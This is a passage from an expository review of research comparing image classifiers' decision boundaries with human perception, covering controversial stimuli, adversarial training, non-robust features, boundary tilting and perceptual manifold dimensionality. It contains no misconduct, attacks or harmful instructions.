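Near that angle, the two animals were about equally probable as the model's first word, but the model still usually named only one. In the LLaVA model that Takatsuki and colleagues report in most detail, answers naming several animals had a total probability of only about 10%, even though the question asked for every animal in the image. When a picture showed a separate duck and rabbit, such answers had a total probability of at least 98%. The models also described the ambiguous pictures as containing one object. When the prompt specified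 two animals, some models named both, so a model's usual answer can hide the fact that two animals were almost equally probable, much as a forced choice does.

People usually report one interpretation of the duck–rabbit at a time, but they can switch between the two as they keep looking. The vision-language models in the experiment process a fixed image and give one answer, so the experiment couldn't test for switching. It also didn't compare people and models on the generated pictures. Another such model checked those pictures, and the human comparisons come from earlier studies of ambiguous drawings.

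## What people see where two classifiers disagree

Experimenters use boundary images to test whether people find an image ambiguous when one network scores two labels equally. A controversial stimulus is an image to which two networks confidently assign different labels. A person's answer can't match both, so every answer counts against at least one network. Experimenters can therefore compare how closely different networks' decision boundaries match people's, even if none matches exactly.

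### Two borders on one series of pictures

Suppose a series of pictures changes gradually from a clear ship at position 0 to a clear car at position 1. One classifier switches from "ship" to "car" at 0.3 and another at 0.7. Below 0.3 and above 0.7 they give the same label, so people's answers there can't show which one better matches human perception. Between those points, the first classifier labels the pictures "car" and the second labels them "ship".

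A person whose border is at 0.4 answers "car" from 0.4 onwards, which covers three quarters of the disputed stretch. If the pictures are evenly spaced, this person agrees with the first classifier on 75% of them and with the second on 25%. For any border m between 0.3 and 0.7, the share on which the person agrees with the first classifier is (0.7 − m)/0.4. This share is more than half when m is below 0.5, where the person's border is closer to the first classifier's than to the second's.

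A single picture at 0.5 would also show which classifier's border is closer to a person's, but a picture at 0.65 might not. Someone whose border is at 0.6 would answer "car" there despite being closer to the second classifier. Searches for controversial stimuli usually maximize the confidence of the less confident classifier. If both margins grow by 20 per unit of distance from the border, the search ends at 0.5, where each margin is 4 and each classifier gives its own label a probability of 0.98.

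The comparison shows only which classifier's border is nearer to the person's. A person with a border at 0.5 matches each classifier half the time, and would do the same if the classifiers switched labels at 0.49 and 0.51. Real images also vary in thousands of ways at once, so one that the classifiers disagree on may look like neither class. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte explains in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* that when two models disagree, at least one is wrong, and both may be.

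### Digits and small photographs

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, introduced the method for comparing image classifiers with people. They replaced each network's softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for every class, so a model could detect two digits in a picture or none. To find an image that model 1 would read as a 7 and model 2 as a 3, they maximised

score = min{ p₁(7), 1 − p₁(3), p₂(3), 1 − p₂(7) }

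The score is high only if each model detects its own digit and rejects the other's. For example, if the four terms are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, the score is 0.80. Golan and colleagues required a score of at least 0.75. They started each search from random noise, so any recognisable shape had to come from the models rather than a photograph.

The researchers compared nine models on MNIST digits and seven on CIFAR-10 photographs. Most were discriminative models, which learn only to map pictures to labels, and some of these had adversarial training. Others were generative classifiers, which also learn what pictures of each class look like. The analysis-by-synthesis model (ABS), for instance, has a separate picture model for each digit and picks the digit whose model best accounts for the image. For CIFAR-10, they included a hybrid, the Joint Energy Model (JEM), which is an ordinary network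 trained both to classify pictures and to recognise which ones resemble its training data.

Thirty people judged 720 images of controversial digits and 100 of ordinary ones. For each image, they rated the probability that each digit from 0 to 9 was present, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100%, so people could report seeing both of the classifiers' digits or neither. Most of the experiments on adversarial images didn't allow this.

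Another 60 people judged controversial CIFAR-10 images, in two groups of 30 that each saw a new set of 420. The instructions were less neutral this time because, in pilot runs, a few people had given zero to every class whenever an image looked unnatural. Golan and colleagues therefore told participants that each image contained hints of at least one class and promised a bonus for detecting them. As a result, the CIFAR-10 ratings don't measure how often people would have seen none of the classes without this prompting.

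### Which models predicted people best

Golan and colleagues scored each model by correlating its probabilities with each person's ratings, then averaging the correlations over people. A score of 1 would mean perfect correspondence.

| Images | Model | Controversial images | Ordinary test images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VGG, standard | 0.434 | 0.919 | 0.516 |
| MNIST | Adversarially trained (l2) | 0.565 | 0.887 | 0.623 |
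| MNIST | Generative, pixel comparison with training examples | 0.621 | 0.675 | 0.632 |
| MNIST | Generative, ABS | 0.671 | 0.779 | 0.699 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, standard | 0.166 | 0.894 | 0.302 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet, standard | 0.162 | 0.795 | 0.268 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained (l-infinity) | 0.340 | 0.696 | 0.387 |
| CIFAR-10 | Generative, pixel comparison with training examples | 0.080 | 0.133 | 0.114 |
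| CIFAR-10 | Hybrid, JEM | 0.351 | 0.827 | 0.434 |

ABS predicted people's ratings best on MNIST and JEM predicted them best on CIFAR-10, but neither reached the noise ceiling. The ranking was different for ordinary pictures. Standard networks predicted people's ratings of ordinary digits better than ABS did, so a test on ordinary pictures can reveal little about the rest of image space.

Pictures made so that two standard networks would disagree usually looked meaningless to people. When one of the two models was generative, the picture was almost always a recognisable digit, and people read it as the digit that the generative model detected. On CIFAR-10, pictures made so that JEM and an adversarially trained network would disagree often showed JEM's class, but some showed the other network's class, both classes or neither.

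The researchers tested several other explanations for the success of ABS. Training ten separate VGG networks, one per digit, didn't produce the same advantage, so having one network per class can't explain it. Training a VGG on non-digits as well as digits didn't stop it from detecting digits in meaningless pictures. ABS also kept its advantage when the searches started from real digits instead of noise.

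It's less clear that ABS's class boundaries match people's. A model that is confident only about very typical digits would win this kind of contest, because the search would have to produce such a digit to get a high-confidence label. People would then agree with the model's label for that image, even if its confidence was far too low on untidy digits that people read easily. ABS's lower score on ordinary digits partly fits this explanation, although it mislabels only 1% of them, so the shortfall is mainly in its probabilities.

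JEM has the same architecture as the Wide-ResNet in the table, so comparing the two better isolates the effect of training. JEM scored more than twice as high on controversial images, but training may not be the only cause, because JEM also adjusts its representation of each picture before classifying it. Its advantage over the adversarially trained networks on controversial images was not statistically significant.

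Experimenters can also avoid meaningless pictures by using real photographs. Wang (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, searched a large unlabelled collection for the photographs on which pairs of ImageNet classifiers disagreed most, then used people's labels to compare eleven classifiers. But this method tests decision boundaries only where real photographs exist.

### Four adversarially trained ImageNet networks

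Reznik and colleagues applied the method to larger photographs and adversarially trained networks. They used two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L, all trained on images with perturbations of up to 4 grey levels per pixel value.

To get recognisable pictures, they searched among the outputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. BigGAN turns 128 random numbers and a list of class weights into a picture. The search could change the random numbers and the balance between two classes, such as lion and container ship, but they kept all other class weights at zero. They also capped the length of the vector formed by the random numbers slightly above its usual value, to keep the inputs similar to those BigGAN had learned from.

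If the first network was to label the picture A and the second B, the program minimised

penalty = −ln p₁(A) − ln p₂(B)

The penalty is 0.21 when both probabilities are 0.9 but 4.62 when one is 0.99 and the other 0.01, so a high probability from one network isn't enough to keep the penalty low. In each of up to 500 rounds, the search method, CMA-ES, generates 22 candidate pictures, scores them with both networks and shifts towards the better ones. It needs only the probabilities, so it would also work on a network whose gradients are unavailable or misleading.

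Reznik and colleagues chose four animals (lion, golden retriever, tailed frog and indigo bird) and four vehicles (race car, container ship, military plane and garbage truck). These eight classes give 56 ordered pairs, since an image that the first network labels a lion and the second a ship is a separate case from the reverse. For each ordered pair and each of the six pairs of networks, they ran the search at least eight times and kept the three most controversial images, 1,008 in total. For the most controversial image in each set of three, the networks gave their respective target classes an average probability of 0.99, counting only the two target classes. These images are therefore far from a tie between those two classes, although a third class could have had a higher logit because the selection rule didn't exclude that.

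Sixty people recruited online each judged 168 images without a time limit, and every image received ten answers. They chose one of the two target labels and marked the choice as "certain", "hesitating" or "guessing". They couldn't answer "both" or "neither".

| Answers on images targeting the network | Match with the network | Match with the majority of the other nine people |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 48.6–51.3% | 85.0–86.8% |
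| Images on which all ten people agreed | 45.3–54.5% | 100% |
| Answers marked "certain" | 48.0–52.6% | 92.6–93.5% |

The ranges cover the four networks. No network predicted people's judgments at a rate reliably different from 50%, even when people were unanimous or certain, and all four did so far less accurately than people predicted one another. Reznik and colleagues conclude that the networks' category borders differ markedly from people's.

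### Why the average had to be 50%

The figures near 50% are weaker evidence than they look. On every image, the two networks chose different labels from the two offered, so each person's answer matched exactly one network. If people matched ResNet-101 on 55% of the images where it disagreed with Swin-L, they matched Swin-L on the other 45%. Each network was paired with each of the other three on the same number of images, so the average over all four must be 50% however people answer. The reported figures, 51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6%, do average 50.0%.

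The same constraint applies to unanimous images and to "certain" answers. If all ten people see a lion, the network that classified the image as "lion" matches all ten answers and the other network matches none. Unanimity therefore couldn't have raised all four networks' scores at once, and the four results near 50% shouldn't count as four separate failures.

An individual network could still have done much better than the others, as Reznik and colleagues showed with a simulation. They treated each network in turn as the average person, turning its preferences into probabilities for the two labels. They then drew simulated answers, with enough randomness that the simulated people disagreed about as often as the real ones. The network that supplied the preferences matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the answers on images targeting it.

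If one network had scored 87% in the real experiment, the other three would have averaged about 38%. Instead, when two networks were compared, people agreed with the more successful one at most 57.9% of the time, and no comparison differed reliably from an even split. The simulation shows that the method does not force every individual network to 50%, so it is informative that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

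An even split still doesn't measure how far the classifiers' borders are from people's, as the classifiers that switched at 0.49 and 0.51 show. It also doesn't show how common such disagreements are, because the program searched for them. They don't seem to be very hard to find, since the first eight searches per combination supplied 991 of the 1,008 images. Each image is also an individual counterexample. If ten people see a lion and a network scores "container ship" much higher than "lion", then regardless of the average, the network is wrong about that image by human standards.

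Reznik and colleagues also used a score that ranks answers by confidence and gives the two classes opposite signs, so that 1 means perfect correspondence and 0 means none. The scores were 0.148 for ConvNeXt-L and 0.102 for ResNet-101, both reliably above zero, while Swin-L's 0.074 and ViT-B's 0.021 were not. Since the networks matched people only half the time, a positive score means that the matches tended to involve more confidence than the mismatches. The convolutional networks' preferences therefore had some relation to people's. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgements*, by Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, had earlier compared language models in a similar way, using pairs of sentences.

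### Networks that the search did not target

A fairer test uses a network that played no part in making the image, because its score isn't fixed at 50% and its answers can match people's on every picture. Reznik and colleagues tested each of the four networks on the 504 images made with pairs of the other three. The networks matched 64.6% to 72.0% of people's answers, all reliably above chance but below the noise ceiling.

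They tested 17 more adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by their accuracy under attack. They left out close relatives of the networks they had used to make the images. The 17 networks matched between 60.7% and 73.2% of answers, compared with 85.9% for the majority answer of the other nine people.

A majority vote is a demanding standard, since it removes much of the variation between individuals. A single network is more like a single person, so Reznik and colleagues also compared individuals:

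| Comparison on the same 1,008 images | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| One person with another | 81.3% |
| One of the 17 networks with a person | 67.3% |
| One of the 17 networks with another | 67.2% |

The gap between the first two rows is 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). This gap is the experiment's best evidence that the networks classify these images differently from people, because neither disagreement among people nor the 50% constraint can produce it. The networks also differed a good deal from one another (last row), so they don't share a single alternative set of borders.

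The difference between the targeted and untargeted results has a parallel in language research. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied tests built by removing questions that were easy for one model, or by asking people to write questions that it got wrong. Scores generally fell, but disproportionately for the model used to build the tests. The filtering also tended to keep questions on which human annotators disagreed. Such disagreement is mostly absent for Reznik and colleagues' images.

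Even the untargeted networks were at some disadvantage. Whatever answer a person gave for an image, at least one network gave a different one, and other networks with similar training may make similar mistakes. The researchers had no equivalent way to search for images that would mislead a particular person. The 14-point gap therefore applies to this selected set and probably overstates the difference on typical BigGAN pictures. Showing people mixtures of the same classes that the program hadn't selected for disagreement would help measure by how much.

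### Confident networks and clear pictures

People agreed about most of these images. A nine-to-one split on every image would produce 80% agreement between individuals, close to the observed 81.3%. A typical image therefore wasn't ambiguous between its two labels, at least across the group. The shared-border argument predicts the opposite for a boundary image. The two networks strongly preferred opposite labels, but most people readily chose one of the two.

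Pictures on which networks confidently disagree can also divide people, as they did in Wei and colleagues' digit experiment. The choice of classes may explain the difference. People sometimes write shapes between a 4 and a 9, but there is no familiar shape between a lion and a container ship, so one of the two may dominate the picture.

People had only two labels to choose from, so the agreement doesn't show that they recognised every object. Reznik and colleagues inspected the images themselves and report that some forms were easy to recognise and others were ambiguous or hard to describe. Even "certain" might mean only that one label was clearly better than the other.

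### How a network can steer people and still disagree with them

These results are compatible with Gaziv and colleagues' finding that perturbations from adversarially trained networks can make people see another animal, because a network can share features with people and still place its boundary elsewhere. Suppose a series of pictures runs from a lion at 0 to a frog at 1, and the same changes move two networks and a person toward the answer "frog". If the networks switch at 0.3 and 0.7 and the person at 0.5, perturbations from either network could change the person's answer from lion to frog if they continued to the end of the series. Each network would still label some pictures in between differently from the person.

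Adversarial training does little to prevent this, because it constrains a network's outputs only near its training photographs. Changing every value in a 224-by-224 colour picture by 4 grey levels gives an l2 distance of about 6, compared with about 130 between two typical ImageNet photographs. Reznik and colleagues point out that the training objective does not directly specify where borders should run outside these small neighbourhoods. Their search could reach any image BigGAN could generate, and people often classified the resulting images consistently.

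Adversarial training may still bring a network's borders somewhat closer to people's. In Golan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the adversarially trained networks predicted people's ratings of controversial images about twice as well as the standard VGG-16 and Wide-ResNet did. Among Reznik and colleagues' 17 networks, higher accuracy under attack didn't reliably go with closer agreement with people. But a correlation across so few networks has to reach about 0.5 to be distinguishable from zero. All 17 had also been adversarially trained, so the comparison can't show what adversarial training itself contributes.

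## Why network boundaries differ from human ones, and what that shows

People usually see only the original class in a boundary image made from a standard network, and they often disagree with adversarially trained networks too. Researchers have suggested that networks use features people don't, that their boundaries lie close to photographs in directions where photographs hardly vary, or that they assign far too many images to each class. These explanations overlap, but they sometimes lead to different predictions about what people will see. In some cases no explanation is needed, because the classes themselves overlap and nobody could say which one a picture shows.

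### Predictive features that people don't use

Training rewards a network for correct labels, whatever patterns it uses to find them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the class well but mean nothing to people, and that networks learn these alongside features people recognize, such as ears and tails.

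They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning it tends to be high for one class and low for the other. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker changes every picture as harmfully as the perturbation budget allows. They call a useful feature that fails this test non-robust.

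A small example shows how a non-robust feature can bring the boundary close. Suppose a picture consists of only two numbers, "contour" and "speckle", which vary independently and follow normal distributions:

| | Average for ships | Average for cars | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contour | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| Speckle | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.05 |

If ships and cars are equally common, the best classifier weights each number by its average for ships divided by its variance. This gives contour a weight of 1 and speckle a weight of 0.1/0.0025 = 40. This classifier mislabels 1.3% of pictures, while one that uses contour alone mislabels 16%.

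For the average ship, the margin is 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. The weights have an l2 length of about 40, so the boundary is about 5/40 = 0.125 away, while the average car is 2 away. The nearest boundary image has a contour of 0.997 and a speckle of −0.025. An observer who uses only contour would notice almost no change and would still consider a ship 88% likely.

Real photographs don't come with labelled features, so Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training networks on pictures with apparently wrong labels. They altered each training photograph slightly so that a standard network chose another class, then relabelled the picture as that class. A dog altered towards "cat" still looked like a dog but was labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

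| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed class for each original class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The network in the last row labelled 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, when guessing would give 10%. If every dog in the training set has the label "cat", a network that learns from visible shapes should call real dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong. This network must have learned mainly from the perturbations, so they contain patterns that also occur in real cats.

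Two objections limit this conclusion. Gabriel Goh found that the perturbations also alter the robust features slightly, which can account for a small part of the accuracy with random labels. This matters less with the fixed labels, where the visible features indicate the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn anything useful about ordinary photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can also have other causes.

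On this account, a standard network's boundary image contains just enough of the second class's non-robust features to balance everything that still looks like the first class, so people should see only the original object. An adversarially trained network has to rely more on robust features, so its boundary images should show visible signs of the second class. The wheels on Paiton and colleagues' ships fit this prediction. In the example, a classifier that ignored speckle would put the boundary at a contour of zero, where an observer who uses contour is also undecided. However, Ilyas and colleagues did not test human observers, and they formally define "non-robust" only in terms of a perturbation budget. It is a further claim that people don't use these features, and the human experiments on standard networks broadly support it.

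### Real patterns or artefacts?

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, accepts that the features help predict labels but doubts that this shows what they are. A lens flare in a photograph can reveal a bright light outside the frame, but it comes from the camera's optics and isn't an object in the scene. Some features that networks use may likewise be artefacts of deep learning. Others may be real properties of cats and ships that people can't perceive because human eyesight is too coarse or because the pattern is spread too thinly over the whole picture.

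Buckner connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before a certain time and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green", so past success alone can't show which description to extend to new cases. W. V. Quine suggested that evolution has given people a sense of similarity that picks out useful properties. Buckner points out that this gives people some reason to trust the features they use, but doesn't show that all other features are unreliable.

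A human test can't show whether the network's extra feature is a real property of cars or an artefact, because people would see only the ship in the boundary image either way. The distinction affects how to interpret the disagreement, since a network using a real feature may be picking up evidence that people miss, while an artefact gives less reason to think that the network has learned anything about cars. The relabelling experiment can't settle the question either, because it trains and tests networks on photographs from the same collection. A feature that stopped predicting the class in photographs from different cameras and places would be more likely to be an artefact.

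### Boundaries tilted towards the photographs

A linear classifier can reach a tie by adding up 150,528 tiny changes, but Tanay and Griffin (2016) argue in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the number of pixels is not a sufficient explanation by itself. Adding pixels increases the effect of a perturbation, but it also increases the score of the original picture. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish 3s from 7s, once on 28-by-28-pixel digits and once on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200. Both versions had an error rate of 2.7%, and the perturbations needed to mislead them were about equally visible.

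Tanay and Griffin also give an example in which a boundary image is what the shared-border argument predicts. The left half of every picture is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the noise and use the whole right half, so moving a picture to the boundary turns its right half grey. They say people perceive the result as between the two classes, though they didn't test this. Someone who had to name the picture might instead say "neither", but the change to it is easy to see.

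They explain less favorable cases by noting that photographs vary a lot in some directions of image space and very little in others. Tilting a flat boundary along a direction with little variation brings it closer to the photographs but hardly changes how it divides them. In one of their examples, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another, and tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the labels of only 0.2% of the pictures. By their formula for data with no variation in the tilted direction, the same tilt would reduce the boundary's distance from the pictures to about one sixth of what it was.

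The tilt is measured against the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns a picture to the class whose average picture is closer. In the contour and speckle example, the best classifier's boundary is tilted by about 83 degrees, which lowers the error rate from about 16% to 1.3%. A boundary can also tilt without reducing error. Suppose every picture has a third number that is always zero. Giving that number a weight of 400 changes no labels, but it cuts the average ship's distance to the boundary from 0.125 to 0.012.

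Tanay and Griffin call the adversarial examples from useless tilts "type 2" and attribute them to overfitting, in which a classifier fits accidental details of its training data. In their experiments with linear classifiers, regularisation, a penalty on large weights, controlled how much the classifier tilted. Very strong regularisation produced the nearest-centroid classifier, and very weak regularisation produced strong adversarial examples. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) shows that ordinary training can also produce a badly tilted yet optimal classifier on the data. If an input number is zero in every training example, its weight has no effect on the training error, so gradient descent doesn't change that weight.

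The relabelling experiment helps distinguish useful tilts from useless ones. A new network couldn't learn to recognise cats from a number that is always zero in real photographs. Because the new network did learn, at least some of the directions must be informative. Nakkiran's uninformative perturbations are closer to what a useless tilt would produce. With either kind of tilt, people should see only the original class in a standard network's boundary image.

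Adversarial training should reduce either kind, since a boundary close to the photographs makes a network easy to mislead. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that this is why perturbations from adversarially trained networks look more meaningful. The shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it. If the boundary no longer tilts along directions in which photographs hardly vary, the shortest path has to follow directions in which they do vary, so the altered picture stays closer to real ones. The mathematical analysis by Ilyas and colleagues of two normally distributed classes is consistent with this. As training allows larger perturbations, the classifier puts less weight on directions with little variation, and its gradient can line up better with the difference between the class averages.

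### Classes that take in almost any image

The tilting account concerns the boundary near photographs, whereas Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, consider every image that a network would accept as a member of a class. They define the network's "perceptual manifold" for class c as the set of images x with p(c | x) > 0.9. They claim that this set extends in far more directions than the corresponding human one, so every photograph is close to every class.

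To sample the set for "cat", they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is more than 90% confident that the picture shows a cat. They repeat this many times and measure how widely the results spread. Their main measure is the participation ratio:

d = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

Here, λ_j is the variance of the samples along the j-th of a set of orthogonal directions. If the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in the others, d is (1 + 1)²/(1 + 1) = 2. If the variances are 9 and 1, d is 100/82 ≈ 1.2, because most of the variance is along one direction. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gives only a lower bound for the networks' sets.

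| Set of images | Participation ratio | Number of pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | 3,072 |
| One class of a standard CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 | 3,072 |
| One class of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, on average | about 250 | 3,072 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | about 20 | 150,528 |
| One class of a standard ResNet-50 | over 130,000 | 150,528 |

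"Exponential" refers to volume. A grid with two positions in each direction has about a million points in 20 dimensions and about 10⁹²¹ in 3,060. Salvatore and colleagues found a similar spread for CLIP, which matches pictures with captions. They required a higher similarity score than ordinary photographs usually reach, and the images that met it for "a photo of a bedroom" still looked like noise. A caption of random letters gave about the same dimension.

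A simplified model shows why dimension should affect distance. If two random points have coordinates uniform between 0 and 1, their difference has a variance of 1/6 in each coordinate, so the squared distance between them averages 512 in D = 3,072 dimensions. If a large ellipsoid that extends in d dimensions replaces one of the points, moving within it can remove most of the difference in those dimensions, but the other D − d dimensions still contribute (D − d)/6. In this model, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that extends in all dimensions.

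This illustrates the idea but doesn't explain why the boundary is so close to real photographs. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, whereas a change with an l2 length of 0.25 is enough to reach the boundary of Paiton and colleagues' standard network from nearly every CIFAR-10 photograph. The shape and position of the set must explain the rest, and the participation ratio doesn't describe them.

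Salvatore and colleagues tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of which had some form of adversarial training. As predicted, networks with higher accuracy under attack had lower-dimensional classes. The search also had to move farther from random noise to reach lower-dimensional classes, with squared distances ranging from almost zero to about 600. Distances from photographs followed the same pattern but were slightly shorter.

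These two results are less independent than they seem. The search stops as soon as confidence passes 0.9, so if the class is always nearby, each sample is almost the same as the noise it started from. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so the samples do too. A participation ratio near 3,060 is therefore mostly a consequence of nearly every noise picture being close to one that the network confidently classifies as "cat". The results are also only correlations, and adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robustness separately, so they don't show that reducing the dimension would by itself make a network robust.

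The human estimate is even weaker, because Salvatore and colleagues derived it from photographs without asking people. People also recognise cats in drawings, paintings and heavily speckled images, so they would call a much broader set of pictures cats than just cat photographs. The true difference is therefore probably smaller than 10 versus 3,060, but it is still likely to be very large, since hardly anyone would confidently call random noise a cat.

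For a boundary image that starts from a photograph, this account predicts the same result as the others, but its predictions are more specific for images that start from noise. With a standard network, people should see neither class, as they did in most of Golan and colleagues' pictures designed to make two standard networks disagree. With the most robust networks, people should sometimes recognise the class, but only if its dimension is low. In samples from a network with 71% accuracy under attack, Salvatore and colleagues could recognise the horse, dog and deer, classes with participation ratios of 80 to 140. They recognised nothing in samples from a network with 43% accuracy under attack, where the ratios were between about 1,400 and 3,000. These are their own impressions of a few samples, so a test with observers would be useful.

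They also criticise the explanation based on predictive features. They argue that if such features were the only cause, robust networks should just ignore them, but in fact the whole set of accepted images shrinks. This argument isn't decisive, because a network that stops responding to thousands of faint patterns would presumably also stop accepting the noise images that contain them.

### When the classes themselves overlap

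So far, a clear-looking boundary image has been a sign that the network's boundary is in the wrong place by human standards. But some boundary images should be ambiguous, even for a perfect classifier. If half the people who draw a certain shape mean a 4 and the other half mean a 9, neither a person nor a classifier can reliably tell from the shape alone which digit the writer meant.

The best possible classifier, called a Bayes classifier, chooses whichever class is more probable given the picture, so its boundary consists of the pictures for which two classes are equally probable. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that such a classifier has no adversarial examples if the data cover every possible picture, but can have them if the data leave gaps, because the data don't determine the right label for a picture that never occurs. Nearly all possible pictures fall in such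 gaps, so even a network with perfect accuracy on photographs could have boundary images that look clear to people.

A genuine tie can also look clear to an observer who doesn't use all the evidence. In the contour and speckle example, the classifier is the best possible, and a ship and a car are equally probable at its boundary, but an observer who uses only contour still sees a ship. So "ambiguous to everyone" must mean ambiguous to everyone who has the same evidence. The 4s and 9s meet this condition better than most photographs because the strokes that distinguish the digits are easy to see.

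Adversarial training may not change much in such cases. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) studies the two-class classifier with the lowest possible error under attack. In its examples, this classifier's boundary is often near the ordinary Bayes boundary. But the two boundaries can also be far apart. If an attacker can change speckle by more than 0.1, the average ship's speckle can become that of a car, and a robust classifier has to rely mostly on contour.

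In *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, Kamberov asks which classification problems allow a robust classifier. He calls two pictures Doppelgängers if a person can't tell them apart in a given context. A classifier is "regular" if it always gives Doppelgängers the same label, and a problem is "well defined" if some regular classifier uses all the labels.

Many problems fail this test because two stimuli can each be indistinguishable from a third but distinguishable from each other. Suppose people can't distinguish two grey patches whose brightness differs by less than 2%, and a classifier has to label patches from 100 to 200 units as "dark" or "light". A chain of 36 steps, each slightly under 2%, leads from 100 to 200. If the two ends have different labels, the label must change between two neighbouring patches that look the same. Kamberov concludes that no training method can remove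 this kind of error, and the same applies whenever a chain of Doppelgängers connects the classes.

The result is mathematical, and it applies in practice only if such chains connect real classes. A gradual series of pictures from a duck to a rabbit suggests that they sometimes do. Near the middle of the series, a boundary image could be ambiguous to both people and the network. But the argument doesn't determine where the label should change. A classifier that switches from "dark" to "light" at 110 and one that switches at 150 both separate a pair of Doppelgängers, though people might find the boundary patch ambiguous only at 150. The impossibility of a perfect classifier therefore doesn't justify a badly placed boundary.

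Kamberov goes further and describes class boundaries as artefacts of how researchers measure distance, because studies suggest that natural categories have no sharp borders. But the shared-border argument requires only a region where people's answers change, not a sharp line. The point of subjective equality marks the middle of that region even when the change is gradual.

### When people see a change and the network doesn't

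A search for the nearest boundary image finds places where the network changes its answer before people would. It can't find places where the network changes too late, because by then people have already changed their answer or given up while the network's margin is still large. A program that called every picture a ship would be useless, but no perturbation could make it misclassify a ship, because it would have no boundary.

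In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) searches for such late changes. He reverses the aims of an ordinary attack by setting a minimum size for the perturbation and trying to keep the label. At each step, the program alters the picture to make the network more confident of the original class, then moves it further from the photograph if it has come too close.

He made these pictures from CIFAR-10 photographs with a ResNet-18 and showed some of them to five people, who could also answer "cannot tell". As a control, he showed them photographs with random noise of the same l2 length. The network labelled all the attack pictures correctly, with almost complete confidence.

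| l2 length of the change | People correct, attack | People correct, random noise | "Cannot tell", attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 85% | 7% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 81% | 0% |
| 5 | 63% | 50% | 11% |
| 8 | 37% | 44% | 37% |
| 12 | 9% | 8% | 78% |
| 16 | 8% | 5% | 83% |

A change of length 16, spread evenly over the picture, alters each value by about 74 grey levels. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 12 to 23 answers for the attack at each size above zero, but the fall from 88% to 8% is too large to be a sampling accident. People did about equally badly with random noise, so the attack isn't especially good at confusing people. It is unusual because it doesn't confuse the network. When Borji gave a second network photographs with random noise, its accuracy fell to 20% at a length of only 5. Networks are therefore insensitive to the large changes that the search selects,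 but not to large changes in general.

The high rate of "cannot tell" answers also limits what the pictures can show about borders between classes. Where the network classified a picture as a ship, people mostly saw nothing they could name, rather than a car. This is evidence that the network's "ship" region extends far into noise, as Salvatore and colleagues claim. A stronger test of the border between ships and cars would turn a ship into a recognisable car while the network still classified it as a ship.

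Model metamers come closer to such a test. Metamers are physically different images that an observer can't tell apart, and a model metamer is an image that a network represents in almost the same way as another image. Jenelle Feather and colleagues studied them in a 2019 paper whose title describes a "divergence from human perceptual systems". Ilyas and colleagues used the same kind of construction for a different purpose. They took a photograph of, for example, a truck, and a second picture chosen regardless of its class. They then altered the second picture until the values in the network's last layer before the logits nearly matched those for the truck.

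With a standard network, the results tended to look like the second picture. If that picture showed a dog, people would see a dog even though the network's internal values nearly matched those for a truck. With an adversarially trained network, the results looked more like the truck. Networks trained in the ordinary way on the pictures made with the adversarially trained network became fairly robust, which suggests that those pictures had lost many of the non-robust features. No observers judged the pictures in either set.

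The altered picture in this example shows both kinds of error. Compared with the dog photograph, it shows oversensitivity, because a small change made the network respond as if to a truck. Compared with the truck photograph, it shows undersensitivity, because the network barely responds when a dog replaces the truck. Similarly, if people switch from "ship" to "car" halfway along a series and the network switches at 0.3, the network switches too early when the series starts from the ship and too late when it starts from the car.

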